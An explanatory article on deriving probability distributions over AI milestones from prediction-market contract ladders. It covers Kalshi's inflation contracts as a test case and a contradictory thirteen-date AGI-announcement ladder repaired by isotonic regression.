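# Recovering probability distributions over AI timelines from prediction-market contract ladders

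## How a set of yes-or-no contracts describes a probability distribution

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts whose payment depends on whether a stated event happens. Some contracts cover milestones in artificial intelligence (AI). A trader can buy one that pays one dollar if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) before a given date, or one that pays if an AI model passes a given score on a mathematics test. A price of 30 cents for such a contract suggests that traders put the chance of the event at about 30%. Several contracts on the same question, with different dates or scores, together describe a probability distribution, which shows how likely the milestone is to arrive in each year or how likely the score is to land in each range. Forecasts of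 when AI will reach given abilities are called AI timelines. Market prices are one source of these forecasts. They update by the hour, and traders who forecast wrongly lose money.

Kalshi and Polymarket both list AI contracts for real money. Kalshi opened in the United States in 2021, supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar contracts. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) notes that it has the same legal status as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Professional trading firms such as Susquehanna keep standing offers to buy and sell there. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, in a digital dollar token called USDC, according to *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*. It also runs a separate platform for US customers.

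Both exchanges have grown very quickly. Trading on all CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (2026), although nearly half of that came from parlays, which are bets on several events at once. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026) puts trading on Polymarket's American platform at about $14.77 billion in October 2026. Far less money is traded on individual AI contracts.

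### Binary contracts and the order book

A binary contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* gives the example of an option that pays a fixed sum if a hurricane reaches Florida before a specified date. An AI contract with a deadline has the same form, but the event is an announcement or a test result.

Every binary contract has two sides, Yes and No. A Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens and a No share pays one dollar if it does not, so one of each always pays exactly one dollar. The exchange issues shares in these pairs. In Polymarket's example, one person offers 60 cents for a Yes share and another offers 40 cents for a No share. The exchange takes the combined dollar, issues one share of each kind, and later pays the dollar to whoever is right, so it has no stake in the outcome.

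If someone could buy a Yes share for 55 cents and a No share for 42, the pair would cost 97 cents and return a dollar whatever happened. This is an arbitrage, a set of trades at available prices that cannot lose money and may make some. Traders who look for arbitrages keep the sum of the two prices close to one dollar.

An exchange of this kind keeps an order book, a list of all standing offers to buy and sell, and does not set prices itself. The bid is the best price at which one can sell now, the ask is the best price at which one can buy now, and the spread is the difference between them. Since a Yes share and a No share are together worth a dollar, an offer to buy one is also an offer to sell the other. Kalshi's *Get Multiple Market Orderbooks* gives the example of a 7-cent bid for Yes, which is equivalent to a 93-cent ask for No. Kalshi therefore publishes only bids, and the Yes ask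 is a dollar minus the best No bid.

The last trade is the price at which a share most recently changed hands. It may be a month old, and it may lie outside the current bid and ask. The large percentage on Polymarket's page is usually the midpoint between the bid and ask, so a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 cents appear as 37%, even though nobody may be willing to trade at 37 cents. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last trade instead. One contract on a page may therefore show a midpoint while another shows a last trade.

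Volume counts all trading since the market opened. Open interest is the number or value of unsettled contracts that people currently hold; CME Group's *Daily Bulletin Glossary* defines it as the "number of open positions". If ten people in turn buy and resell the same share, volume rises with each trade but open interest does not change.

### From a ladder of dates to a distribution

A ladder is a set of binary contracts on the same question that differ only in the date or the score level, and each contract is a rung. For example, an invented ladder on an AI milestone has rungs for four dates. On 1 January 2027, the rung for the end of 2027 costs 20 cents, and the three later ones cost 44, 58 and 65 cents.

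The first step is to read each price as a probability. The cumulative distribution F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, so the prices give an F of 0.20 at the end of 2027, 0.44 at the end of 2028, and so on. F never falls, because a milestone that arrives by the end of 2027 has also arrived by the end of 2028.

The second step is to subtract neighbouring probabilities. The milestone arrives during 2028 if it arrives by the end of 2028 but not by the end of 2027, so the probability is 0.44 − 0.20, or 24%.

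| Deadline | Price of Yes | Probability of arrival in the year | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 20¢ | 20% | 20% |
| End of 2028 | 44¢ | 24% | 30% |
| End of 2029 | 58¢ | 14% | 25% |
| End of 2030 | 65¢ | 7% | 17% |
| Later, or never | no contract | 35% | – |

A trader can carry out this subtraction by buying the 2028 Yes for 44 cents and the 2027 No for 80 cents, a total of $1.24. If the milestone arrives in 2028, both shares pay and the trader receives $2. If it arrives in 2027, only the Yes pays, and if it arrives after 2028 or never, only the No pays, so the trader receives $1 either way. Since $1 is certain to come back, the other 24 cents is in effect the price of a contract that pays $1 only if the milestone arrives in 2028.

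The 35% in the bottom row is the tail mass, the probability left beyond the last rung. It includes the possibility that the milestone never arrives, so the ladder has no average date. It does have a median, the date by which the probability reaches one half. F passes 50% between the end of 2028 (44%) and the end of 2029 (58%). If the 14 points of probability in 2029 are spread evenly over the year, the median falls six fourteenths of the way through it, in early June. If instead the milestone has the same chance of arriving each day, given that it has not yet arrived, the median falls in late May. The prices alone determine only the year of the median, and they would not determine even the year if the last rung were priced below 50 cents.

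The last column holds the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a period given that it has not happened before. For two neighbouring rungs F1 and F2 it is

(F2 − F1) / (1 − F1).

For 2028 this gives 0.24 / 0.80, or 30%. The hazard rate for 2029 is 25%, meaning that if the milestone has not arrived before 2029, it has a 25% chance of arriving that year. This is higher than the 20% chance for 2027. The table gives 2029 a lower probability than 2027, 14% compared with 20%, because the milestone may well have arrived before 2029. The lower probability therefore does not imply that traders expect progress to slow.

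Real contracts have a bid-ask spread, and the spread on an interval is the sum of the spreads on its two contracts. Suppose every rung has a bid two cents below the price in the table and an ask two cents above it. The 2030 interval, nominally 7%, would then cost 11 cents to buy (67 for the later Yes, less 56 for selling the earlier one) and bring in only 3 cents if sold. A 4-cent spread hardly matters for a single price of 65 cents, but the interval's 8-cent spread is larger than its nominal 7-cent price. Its hazard rate could be anywhere from 7.5% to 25%.

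### Score ladders and brackets

Contracts on a test score or an economic statistic usually pay if the result is above a given level, or at or above it, so their prices fall as the level rises. Each price gives 1 − F, the probability that the result is beyond the level, whereas a price in a date ladder gives F. The probability that the result falls between two levels is therefore the lower level's price minus the higher level's, the reverse of the order used for dates.

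Diercks and colleagues give an example using the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US central bank steers. On 22 July 2025, the last trade was at 40 cents for Kalshi's contract on a rate above 4.0% after the December meeting, and at 22 cents for the contract on a rate above 4.25%. The difference of 18 cents gives an 18% probability of a rate above 4.0% and no higher than 4.25%. A contract worded "at least 4.25%" would include 4.25% itself, which "above 4.25%" excludes. When results come in round steps, this difference in wording can move a whole outcome from one interval to the next.

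Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, gives the general rule. If p(c) is the price of the contract that pays when the result exceeds c, the probability of a result between neighbouring levels c₁ and c₂, where c₁ < c₂, is p(c₁) − p(c₂). The probability of a result below the lowest level is 1 minus the price of the contract at that level, and the probability of a result above the highest level is the price of the contract there. A score ladder is therefore open at both ends, whereas a date ladder begins today and is open only in the future. To compute an average from a score ladder, Angelini has to pick a representative value for each open end, and the average depends on that choice when much of the probability lies there.

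A bracket contract pays if the result falls inside a stated range, so its price is already an interval probability and needs no subtraction. For example, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* covers the value that investors will put on Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, when its shares start trading in an initial public offering (IPO). The market has seven brackets and an eighth contract for no IPO by the end of 2027. The prices below come from a snapshot taken between 26 October and 4 November 2026. The page lists the asks for Yes and for No, and each Yes bid below is $1 minus the No ask.

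| Outcome | Yes bid | Yes ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 0.6¢ | 2.4¢ | 1.5¢ |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1¢ | 7.8¢ | 6.45¢ |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7¢ | 68.3¢ | 65.5¢ |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15.0¢ | 21.0¢ | 18.0¢ |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2¢ | 11.1¢ | 7.15¢ |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3¢ | 0.6¢ | 0.45¢ |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.25¢ |
| No IPO by 31 December 2027 | 0.7¢ | 2.5¢ | 1.6¢ |
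| Sum | 87.8¢ | 114.0¢ | 100.9¢ |

Exactly one of the eight contracts will pay, so their probabilities must sum to 100%. The asks sum to 114 cents and the bids to 87.8, so nobody can lock in a profit by buying or selling all eight. The midpoints sum to 100.9 cents. Dividing each by 1.009 makes them sum to 100% and lowers the leading bracket from 65.5% to 64.9%. Adding the probabilities from the lowest bracket up gives the cumulative distribution. If there is an IPO, and if probability is spread evenly within each bracket, the median valuation is about $1.66 trillion.

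Polymarket's page also gives three different figures as the market's probability for the leading bracket, which shows why a quoted percentage should be labeled as a bid, ask or midpoint. The list of outcomes gives 66%, which is the rounded midpoint. The FAQ gives 68%, which is the ask. A short commentary gives 62.8%, which is close to the bid but may be an older figure.

### The origin in option pricing

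The idea of inferring a distribution from a series of prices comes from options theory and is older than these exchanges. A call option gives its owner the right to buy an asset, such as a share, on a fixed date at a fixed price, called the strike, K. If the asset is worth S on that date, the option is worth S − K when S is above K and nothing otherwise. Options exchanges list calls on the same asset at many strikes, which together resemble a contract ladder.

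Breeden and Litzenberger (1978), in *Prices of State-Contingent Claims Implicit in Option Prices*, showed how to get from those prices to probabilities. Let C(K) be the price today of a call with strike K, r the interest rate, T the time until the option expires, and f the probability density of the asset's price on that day. The call's price is its average payoff, discounted for the wait:

C(K) = e^(−rT) × ∫ (S − K) f(S) dS, over all S above K.

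Differentiate once with respect to the strike, and the result is

dC/dK = −e^(−rT) × [1 − F(K)],

which is, apart from the sign and the discount factor, the probability that the asset ends above K. Differentiate again and the density itself appears:

d²C/dK² = e^(−rT) × f(K).

Suppose a trader buys one call with a strike of $100 and sells one with a strike of $101. The pair pays nothing if the asset ends below $100 and one dollar if it ends above $101, with a short slope in between. This is nearly equivalent to a binary contract on the asset ending above $100, and with closer strikes (and proportionally more pairs) the slope disappears. The price of a binary contract is therefore already a first derivative of call prices. Subtracting the prices of two neighbouring rungs gives the probability that the outcome falls between them. With ordinary calls, the same calculation takes three strikes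 and two rounds of subtraction, which magnifies any error in the prices.

This calculation gives risk-neutral probabilities, which are read from prices as if traders valued a dollar equally in every outcome. They obey all the rules of probability, but *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (Chen and Kay, 2026) stresses that a risk-neutral probability is a rescaled price and need not match how often the event occurs.

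A real-world probability, which economists also call a physical probability, is the probability a well-informed forecaster would give that the event will occur. It equals the risk-neutral probability only if a dollar is worth the same to traders whether or not the event happens.

*The Recovery Theorem* (Ross, 2015) describes the price of a dollar in a given outcome as the product of the outcome's natural probability and traders' aversion to risk. If traders all believe that an event has a 20% chance, but a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them if it happens, the risk-neutral probability is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80), or about 27%. The price alone does not distinguish this case from one in which traders believe the chance is 27% and are indifferent to risk.

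### Assumptions behind the subtraction

The calculation works on the invented ladder partly because the prices are consistent with each other. An event must be at least as probable by a later deadline as by an earlier one, a requirement statisticians call monotonicity. If the 2029 rung had cost 41 cents, three cents less than the 2028 rung, the subtraction would have given 2029 a probability of −3%. Angelini attributes small contradictions like this to old quotes, spreads and rungs that trade at different moments. Analysts can repair them in several ways, and the choice matters on a ladder of thirteen dates for an AGI announcement.

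The ladder must also have enough rungs. Angelini discards any moment when the prices identify fewer than three intervals. AI ladders often have only a handful of dates, and then the shape of the curve between those dates comes from the analyst rather than the market, like the choice between May and June above.

The contracts must also be actively traded, and this condition fails most often at the ends of a ladder. When a contract has no trades on a given day, Diercks and colleagues use its last price from an earlier day, and they warn that this often makes prices for extreme outcomes stale. Using the midpoint between bid and ask prices does not solve the problem, because they found that the spreads on those outcomes are occasionally very large. In the Anthropic market, only $10,447 of the $319,365 traded was on the contract for no IPO.

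The rungs must also share one set of rules. If one contract accepts a company's press release as proof of a milestone and another requires a panel of experts to agree, the gap between their prices reflects both the different dates and the different definitions, and no calculation from the prices alone can separate the two effects. Comparisons between exchanges have the same problem because each exchange writes its own rules, even for what sounds like the same event.

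The remaining assumption is that a price equals a belief. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026) describes this as the basic function of such markets, whose prices "will reflect the market participants' aggregate beliefs". Angelini accepts this reading only with caveats about fees, attitudes to risk, thin trading, spreads, traders large enough to move the price, and disagreement among traders. These caveats matter more for an AGI contract that ties up a buyer's money until 2030 than for a contract that settles next week.

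## Inflation contracts on Kalshi, where the method can be checked

Inflation contracts settle every month, so probabilities recovered from their prices can be checked against many outcomes. A contract on an AGI announcement may take years to settle, and its single outcome cannot show whether a price of 20 cents was right. Since 2021, Kalshi has listed ladders on the monthly change in the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes to track what households pay for goods and services. Angelini converted the contract prices into probability distributions and compared them with the inflation figures that followed, for both headline CPI, which includes everything, and core CPI, which leaves out food and energy.

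### One inflation ladder, step by step

Angelini treats each price as a survival probability, the probability of a result beyond the threshold. The subtraction described above for score ladders then gives the probability of each interval, or bin.

Robinhood, a brokerage that passes orders to Kalshi and other exchanges, has a real ladder of this kind in *CPI in October*. Around late June 2026, it showed prices of 83, 75, 59, 39 and 33 cents for contracts on CPI rising by more than 0.0%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, respectively, in October 2026. It did not label the prices as bids, asks or last trades.

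| Change in CPI in October 2026 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0% or less | 100 − 83 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 83 − 75 | 8% |
| 0.2% | 75 − 59 | 16% |
| 0.3% | 59 − 39 | 20% |
| 0.4% | 39 − 33 | 6% |
| 0.5% or more | 33 | 33% |

Each middle row holds a single figure because the contracts settle on the published number, which has one decimal place. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Notification* (2021), which sets out the terms of its CPI contract, requires the result to be strictly greater than the threshold, so the bin between 0.2% and 0.3% can contain only 0.3%.

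All six probabilities are positive, so the ladder satisfies monotonicity, but few forecasters would think 0.4% much less likely than 0.3% while giving a one-in-three chance to 0.5% or more. More than four months before the release, one of the two highest rungs probably had a stale price, and the subtraction cannot reveal that kind of error.

To calculate the mean, Angelini multiplies each bin's probability by a representative value and sums the results. For a closed bin, this value is the midpoint. For an open bin, it is a point just beyond the last threshold, at a distance based on the neighbouring bin's width. Treating the open bins as one step wide gives the October ladder values from −0.05% to 0.45%, a mean of 0.24% and a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points.

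The midpoints are slightly too low for contracts that settle on one decimal place. Using 0.3% for the bin that can hold only 0.3%, and shifting the others in the same way, raises the mean to 0.29%. This may explain part of an error in Angelini's results, where headline inflation was on average 0.049 points above the market's mean, almost exactly half of the 0.1-point step. The gap for core CPI was only 0.026 points, so the midpoints probably don't explain all of the error.

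Distributions tend to narrow as the release approaches. In Angelini's sample, which begins 30 days before release, the median standard deviation for headline CPI was 0.105 points. Robinhood's *CPI in November* lists undated prices of 74, 31 and 7 cents for contracts on changes above −0.2%, −0.1% and 0.0%, ahead of the release due on 10 December 2026. These prices imply a 43% probability of a −0.1% change and a 24% probability of no change, about two thirds in total.

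### Repairing contradictory and stale prices

When a contract for a higher threshold costs more than one for a lower threshold, the bin between them gets a negative probability. Angelini sets that bin to zero and rescales the others to sum to 100%. Diercks and colleagues start from the mode, the most likely result, and build the distribution outward, overriding any price that conflicts with one nearer the middle.

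Suppose contracts on inflation above 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% cost 80, 45, 20 and 24 cents. The last two prices are inconsistent, because inflation can't be more likely to exceed 0.4% than to exceed 0.3%.

| Result | Raw subtraction | Set to zero and rescaled | Built outward from the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or less | 20% | 19.2% | 20% |
| 0.2% | 35% | 33.7% | 35% |
| 0.3% | 25% | 24.0% | 25% |
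| 0.4% | −4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5% or more | 24% | 23.1% | 20% |

Rescaling keeps most of the 24-cent price and takes a little probability from every other bin. Building outward caps the last contract at 20 cents and leaves the middle of the distribution alone. Diercks and colleagues found this more reliable than starting from either end of the ladder, since the outermost contracts trade least. The repair would be wrong, though, if the 24-cent price were fresh and the 20-cent price were old. (Isotonic regression, applied to an AGI ladder in the next section, would move both prices to 22 cents.)

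Neither repair helps if a price is old but consistent with its neighbours. Angelini therefore records the age of every distribution. The average age was about six hours and the maximum was just under 24. Many hours had no trades, even in contracts with substantial open interest.

Bid-ask midpoints did not produce better forecasts than last trades, even though quotes are more current. When Diercks and colleagues recalculated their interest-rate distributions from midpoints, the forecast errors varied far more. A contract on an unlikely result might have a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 30 cents, and the midpoint of 15.5 cents would give that result a large probability that no trade supports.

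### How close the averages came

Angelini's main sample contains 282 distributions for headline CPI, from 46 monthly releases, and 240 for core CPI, from 39 releases. They come from seven fixed times before each release: 30, 14, 7, 3 and 1 days, 6 hours and 1 hour. The table compares the market's mean with forecasts that anyone could have made from past inflation. It gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points of monthly inflation, a measure that gives large misses extra weight.

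| Forecast | Headline CPI | Core CPI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the Kalshi distribution | 0.169 | 0.118 |
| Previous month's figure | 0.331 | 0.122 |
| Average of the last three months | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Average of the last six months | 0.274 | 0.111 |

For headline CPI, the market's error was about 40% smaller than that of the best moving average, but for core CPI, both moving averages did slightly better than the market. This is probably because traders can watch fuel prices during the month, which a moving average of past inflation does not reflect. Core CPI excludes energy and changes less from month to month, so recent figures are a good forecast.

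Professional forecasters are a harder test, because they can also follow fuel prices. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists, on the day of each release since 2022. For year-over-year headline inflation, the mean absolute error (the average size of a miss) was 0.069 percentage points for Kalshi's mean, 0.063 for its median and 0.081 for the consensus. Kalshi and the consensus tied on core CPI at 0.070. On unemployment, Kalshi's mean had an error of 0.117 points against 0.109 for the consensus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

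About 150 days before meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, Kalshi's forecasts of the federal funds rate had errors similar to those of professional forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. By the day of each meeting, the most likely outcome on Kalshi had been correct every time since 2022, while futures on the same rate had a mean absolute error of 0.010 points. Kalshi's perfect record owes much to one meeting, in September 2024, when its traders correctly favoured a half-point cut over a quarter-point cut.

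The ladders also give a full probability distribution, whereas the prices of these futures give only an average expected rate. To get probabilities from that average, analysts usually assume that only two outcomes are possible. Under this assumption, futures prices implied a 75% chance of a quarter-point cut at the September 2025 meeting. Kalshi's ladder gave that cut a lower probability and spread the rest over several outcomes. Options on SOFR, another short-term interest rate, also provide a full distribution, but it is for a three-month average that spans more than one meeting, and SOFR was about 0.06 percentage points above the federal funds rate.

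### Whether the tails predicted high inflation

A distribution can have an accurate mean and still be wrong elsewhere, so Angelini compared the probability of high inflation implied by each ladder one hour before release with how often high inflation followed. The comparison pooled 77 headline and core releases.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. The constant forecast in the table is always f, the frequency with which the event happened, which is known only after the outcomes are in. Its score is f(1 − f).

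| Monthly inflation above | How often it happened | Brier score, Kalshi | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 50.6% | 0.175 | 0.250 |
| 0.4% | 26.0% | 0.140 | 0.192 |
| 0.5% | 14.3% | 0.045 | 0.123 |

Kalshi's probabilities beat the constant forecast at all three levels, and by the widest margin at the most extreme one. They also ranked the releases well. When a release with inflation above 0.5% is paired with one without, Kalshi had given the first a higher probability of exceeding 0.5% in about 93% of such pairs.

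The probabilities were least accurate when they were very low. Angelini sorted the releases into thirds by the probability of inflation above 0.4%. One week before release, the top third had an average probability of 55.5%, and inflation exceeded 0.4% in 52.0% of cases. In the middle third, the average probability was 4.5%, and inflation exceeded 0.4% in 4.2% of cases. In the bottom third, the average probability was zero, but inflation exceeded 0.4% in five of 25 cases.

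These zeros probably come from the method, not traders. Kalshi's 2021 terms set the smallest price step at one cent, so a contract that trades implies a probability of at least 1%. The method can produce a zero if the ladder has no rung at 0.4%. If the top rung is 0.3%, for example, the midpoint rule places all the probability above it at 0.35%, so the probability of more than 0.4% comes out as zero. An analyst who reads an AI ladder beyond its last rung can make the same mistake.

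The market's probability of high inflation also contained information that its mean forecast did not. When one month's inflation was 0.1 percentage points above the forecast in a Reuters poll of economists, the market's mean for the next month stayed close to the new Reuters forecast. But the market's probability that inflation would exceed 0.3% rose by about 4.7 percentage points, even after Angelini adjusted for that new forecast.

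The practical gain was modest. Of 40 headline releases, 13 showed inflation above 0.4%. The Reuters forecast and Kalshi's mean each exceeded 0.4% before eight of those 13, with no false alarms. A rule that predicted inflation above 0.4% whenever its probability was at least 50% caught ten, with one false alarm.

Angelini repeated the analysis with other rules for placing probability within the bins, such as putting it at the lower edge, putting it at the upper edge or spreading it evenly. Under these rules, the 4.7-point rise ranged from 3.9 to 5.7 points. For inflation above 0.5%, the rise ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points, and the lowest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The choice of rule therefore affected the size of the rise, especially further into the tail, but not its direction.

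Stale prices affected the result more than the placement rule did. When Angelini kept only distributions less than an hour old, the rise grew from 4.7 points to 12. That sample is smaller and may differ in other ways, but old prices would leave out part of the market's reaction to news.

Diercks and colleagues tested whole distributions with the probability integral transform. For each release, they calculated the probability that the market had given to a result at or below the actual one. If the distributions are right, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth below 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The results for core CPI and the federal funds rate were consistent with an even spread, both 28 days before the release and on the day itself. The results for headline CPI and unemployment were borderline, mainly because low figures occurred somewhat more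 often than the distributions implied.

That pattern suggests prices slightly overstated the chances of high inflation and high unemployment. Diercks and colleagues point to risk premiums, since traders may pay extra for a contract that pays out in bad times. A similar gap appeared in contracts covering all of 2025, where Kalshi prices implied higher probabilities of inflation above 4% and of a shrinking economy than professional surveys did. Risk premiums, longshot bias or the different views of small investors could explain this gap.

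### What carries over to AI ladders

The subtraction and the repairs work on any ladder. The evidence that the resulting probabilities are accurate is harder to apply to AGI ladders, because it comes from many separate inflation outcomes. A single announcement settles every contract on an AGI ladder, so a ladder with thirteen dates provides only one test of accuracy. If the announcement comes in 2029, every contract with an earlier deadline resolves to No and every contract with a later deadline resolves to Yes.

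Inflation contracts also settle on an official statistic with a publication schedule, and Kalshi ignores later revisions. This arrangement can still fail if the statistic is not published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that the agency could not collect survey data for October 2025 and issued no CPI release for that month. Barchart, a market-data site, counted 11,840 open positions in a single Kalshi contract on the missing figure.

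Under Kalshi's 2021 terms, every contract in a CPI ladder settles as No if no figure appears within a week of the scheduled date. The lowest bin therefore covers both low inflation and a missing figure. The terms that Robinhood lists for October 2026 reduce this problem by allowing the figure to appear up to six months after a shutdown ends. AI contracts can be similarly ambiguous when No covers both a milestone that did not happen and one that happened but was not confirmed in the required way.

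The time to settlement differs even more. Angelini's distributions begin 30 days before a release, and those of Diercks and colleagues about 160 days before a Federal Reserve meeting. Even over periods this short, forecasts are less accurate further from settlement. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a study by Kalshi's own researchers of 2.3 million bets on all subjects, in which the Brier score was 0.02 just before markets closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. Neither figure is much of a guide to the accuracy of a contract that settles in four years.

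Monthly inflation also stays within a narrow range, so a handful of rungs can cover most plausible results, and a poor choice of value for an open bin has little effect on the mean. In the October ladder, a third of the probability lies in the top bin, but moving that bin's representative value up by a tenth of a point raises the mean by only 0.03 points. If a third of the probability in an AI date ladder lies beyond 2030, the open bin includes 2031, 2060 and never, so no choice of value gives a meaningful average.

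Trading is also heavier in inflation contracts than in many AI contracts. *Do Prediction Markets Forecast Cryptocurrency Volatility?* (Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports median open interest of $147,879 in Kalshi's CPI series between January 2023 and March 2026, with spreads of roughly two cents for contracts near 50 cents and five cents for very likely or unlikely results. Trading clustered around the monthly releases, when new information gave people a reason to correct old prices, whereas AI ladders have no such monthly date.

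Accuracy may also depend on the subject. Angelini cites work by Dudley and Magdaleno in which prediction markets forecast infectious diseases less accurately than simple baselines. Traders in inflation contracts can consult published forecasts, follow many of the underlying prices and learn from last month's mistakes. Traders in AGI contracts can also consult forecasts, but they have no past AGI announcements to check them against.

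## Thirteen dates for an AGI announcement, with prices that contradict each other

Kalshi lists thirteen contracts on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. The deadlines fall every three months from 1 July 2026 to 1 January 2029, and then on 1 January 2030 and 1 January 2031. The prices have not always been consistent enough to work out the probability of an announcement in each quarter by subtraction. In early April 2026, the last trade in the April 2028 contract was four cents lower than in the January 2028 contract, which would mean that an announcement was less likely by the later deadline than by the earlier one.

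The contracts pay on an announcement of AGI, whether or not it is true. According to Octagon AI, a site that compares Kalshi prices with its own model's estimates, the company must use specific, explicit wording, reported by an approved news source or in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company might claim AGI for marketing reasons, or build a very capable system and never make the claim. Octagon reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has called AGI an "outdated" concept if it means a single definitive point. The ladder therefore gives a distribution for when a company first announces AGI in explicit terms, which could be before or after the technology exists.

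### The prices in early April 2026

Octagon's snapshot of the thirteen contracts is undated. The latest price change in it is the April 2027 contract's rise from 22 to 31 cents on 8 April 2026. The snapshot lists that contract at 31 cents, so its prices are from 8 April or soon after.

For each contract, Octagon lists the last trade, a Yes price and a No price. It does not label the Yes and No prices as bids or asks, but each pair adds up to between $1.01 and $1.07. Two asks normally add up to more than $1 and two bids to less, so these are almost certainly asks. If so, the Yes bid is $1 minus the No ask. In the table, an arrow marks a last trade lower than the one for the previous deadline.

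| Announcement before | Last trade | Yes bid | Yes ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 17¢ | 11¢ | 16¢ | 13.5¢ |
| 1 October 2026 | 19¢ | 16¢ | 19¢ | 17.5¢ |
| 1 January 2027 | 28¢ | 23¢ | 28¢ | 25.5¢ |
| 1 April 2027 | 31¢ | 30¢ | 31¢ | 30.5¢ |
| 1 July 2027 | 41¢ | 39¢ | 40¢ | 39.5¢ |
| 1 October 2027 | 40¢ ↓ | 40¢ | 41¢ | 40.5¢ |
| 1 January 2028 | 50¢ | 42¢ | 49¢ | 45.5¢ |
| 1 April 2028 | 46¢ ↓ | 46¢ | 52¢ | 49¢ |
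| 1 July 2028 | 52¢ | 49¢ | 54¢ | 51.5¢ |
| 1 October 2028 | 56¢ | 50¢ | 56¢ | 53¢ |
| 1 January 2029 | 59¢ | 59¢ | 63¢ | 61¢ |
| 1 January 2030 | 58¢ ↓ | 61¢ | 62¢ | 61.5¢ |
| 1 January 2031 | 61¢ | 59¢ | 64¢ | 61.5¢ |

The last-traded prices fall three times as the deadline gets later, when they should only rise or stay the same. Subtracting each price from the next therefore gives a probability of −1% for the third quarter of 2027, −4% for the first quarter of 2028 and −1% for the whole of 2029.

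These errors are easy to miss when looking at one contract at a time. Octagon's commentary describes traders as closely divided, with a 56% chance of an announcement by October 2028 "but only 46% by April 2028". Yet the price of the January 2028 contract implies a 50% chance by then, three months before April.

### Whether a trader could profit from the contradictions

If a Yes share for an earlier deadline costs more than one for a later deadline, a trader can try to buy No on the earlier date and Yes on the later one. At the last traded prices, No for January 2028 would cost 50 cents and Yes for April 2028 would cost 46, a total of 96 cents. At least one of the two shares always pays a dollar, so the trader would get back at least that much.

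However, nobody was offering to sell at those prices. The No share for January 2028 cost 58 cents and the Yes share for April 2028 cost 52, so the pair cost $1.10.

| Earlier and later deadline | Cost of the pair at last trades | Cost at the asks |
|---|---|---|
| July 2027 and October 2027 | $0.99 | $1.02 |
| January 2028 and April 2028 | $0.96 | $1.10 |
| January 2029 and January 2030 | $0.99 | $1.03 |

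The same test applies to any two deadlines. In terms of the Yes bid and ask, the pair costs

(1 − earlier bid) + later ask.

Buying YES on a later contract and NO on an earlier one pays at least a dollar, and it costs less than a dollar only if the earlier contract's bid is higher than the later contract's ask. The cheapest of the 78 such pairs among the thirteen contracts, July and October 2027, cost $1.02 before fees, so the ladder contained no arbitrage.

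Traders correct contradictory prices only when the contradiction is larger than the bid-ask spreads, so that the bid for an earlier contract is above the ask for a later one. Arbitrage therefore enforces a weaker rule than monotonicity, which applies to probabilities. An earlier contract's last trade can stay at 50 cents for weeks while a later contract's stays at 46, if nobody will buy the first at 50 or sell the second at 46.

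A trader could still buy the $1.02 pair as a bet. It pays $2 if a company makes the announcement in the third quarter of 2027 and loses two cents otherwise. A trader who gave that quarter a 5% chance would expect to get back $1.05, a gain of about 3% on money that might be unavailable until October 2027. That small return helps explain why the third quarter's price could stay at two cents while the second quarter cost ten (40 cents for the July 2027 Yes, less 30 for selling the April one).

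### Repairing the ladder with isotonic regression

Isotonic regression replaces a set of numbers with the closest set that never falls. If p₁ to p₁₃ are the last trades, it looks for probabilities F₁ to F₁₃ that make

w₁(F₁ − p₁)² + w₂(F₂ − p₂)² + … + w₁₃(F₁₃ − p₁₃)²

as small as possible, on the condition that F₁ ≤ F₂ ≤ … ≤ F₁₃. The weights w allow an analyst to give more influence to some prices than to others. With equal weights, the aim is simply to change the prices as little as possible, and large changes count for more than small ones.

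A method called pool adjacent violators finds the answer without trial and error. It goes through the prices from the earliest date to the latest. Whenever a price is lower than the one before it, the method replaces both with their average. It then checks that this average is not lower than the price before the pair.

The first five prices on the April ladder rise from 17 to 41 cents, but the sixth falls to 40. The method averages 41 and 40 to get 40.5 for both July and October 2027. This is above the 31 cents for April 2027, so no earlier price has to change. The price then rises to 50 cents for January 2028 and falls to 46 for April 2028, so the method averages these to get 48 for both dates, which is above 40.5. The next three prices rise from 52 to 56 to 59. The price for January 2030 is 58, which the method averages with the 59 before it to get 58.5 for both dates. The final price of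 61 stays as it is.

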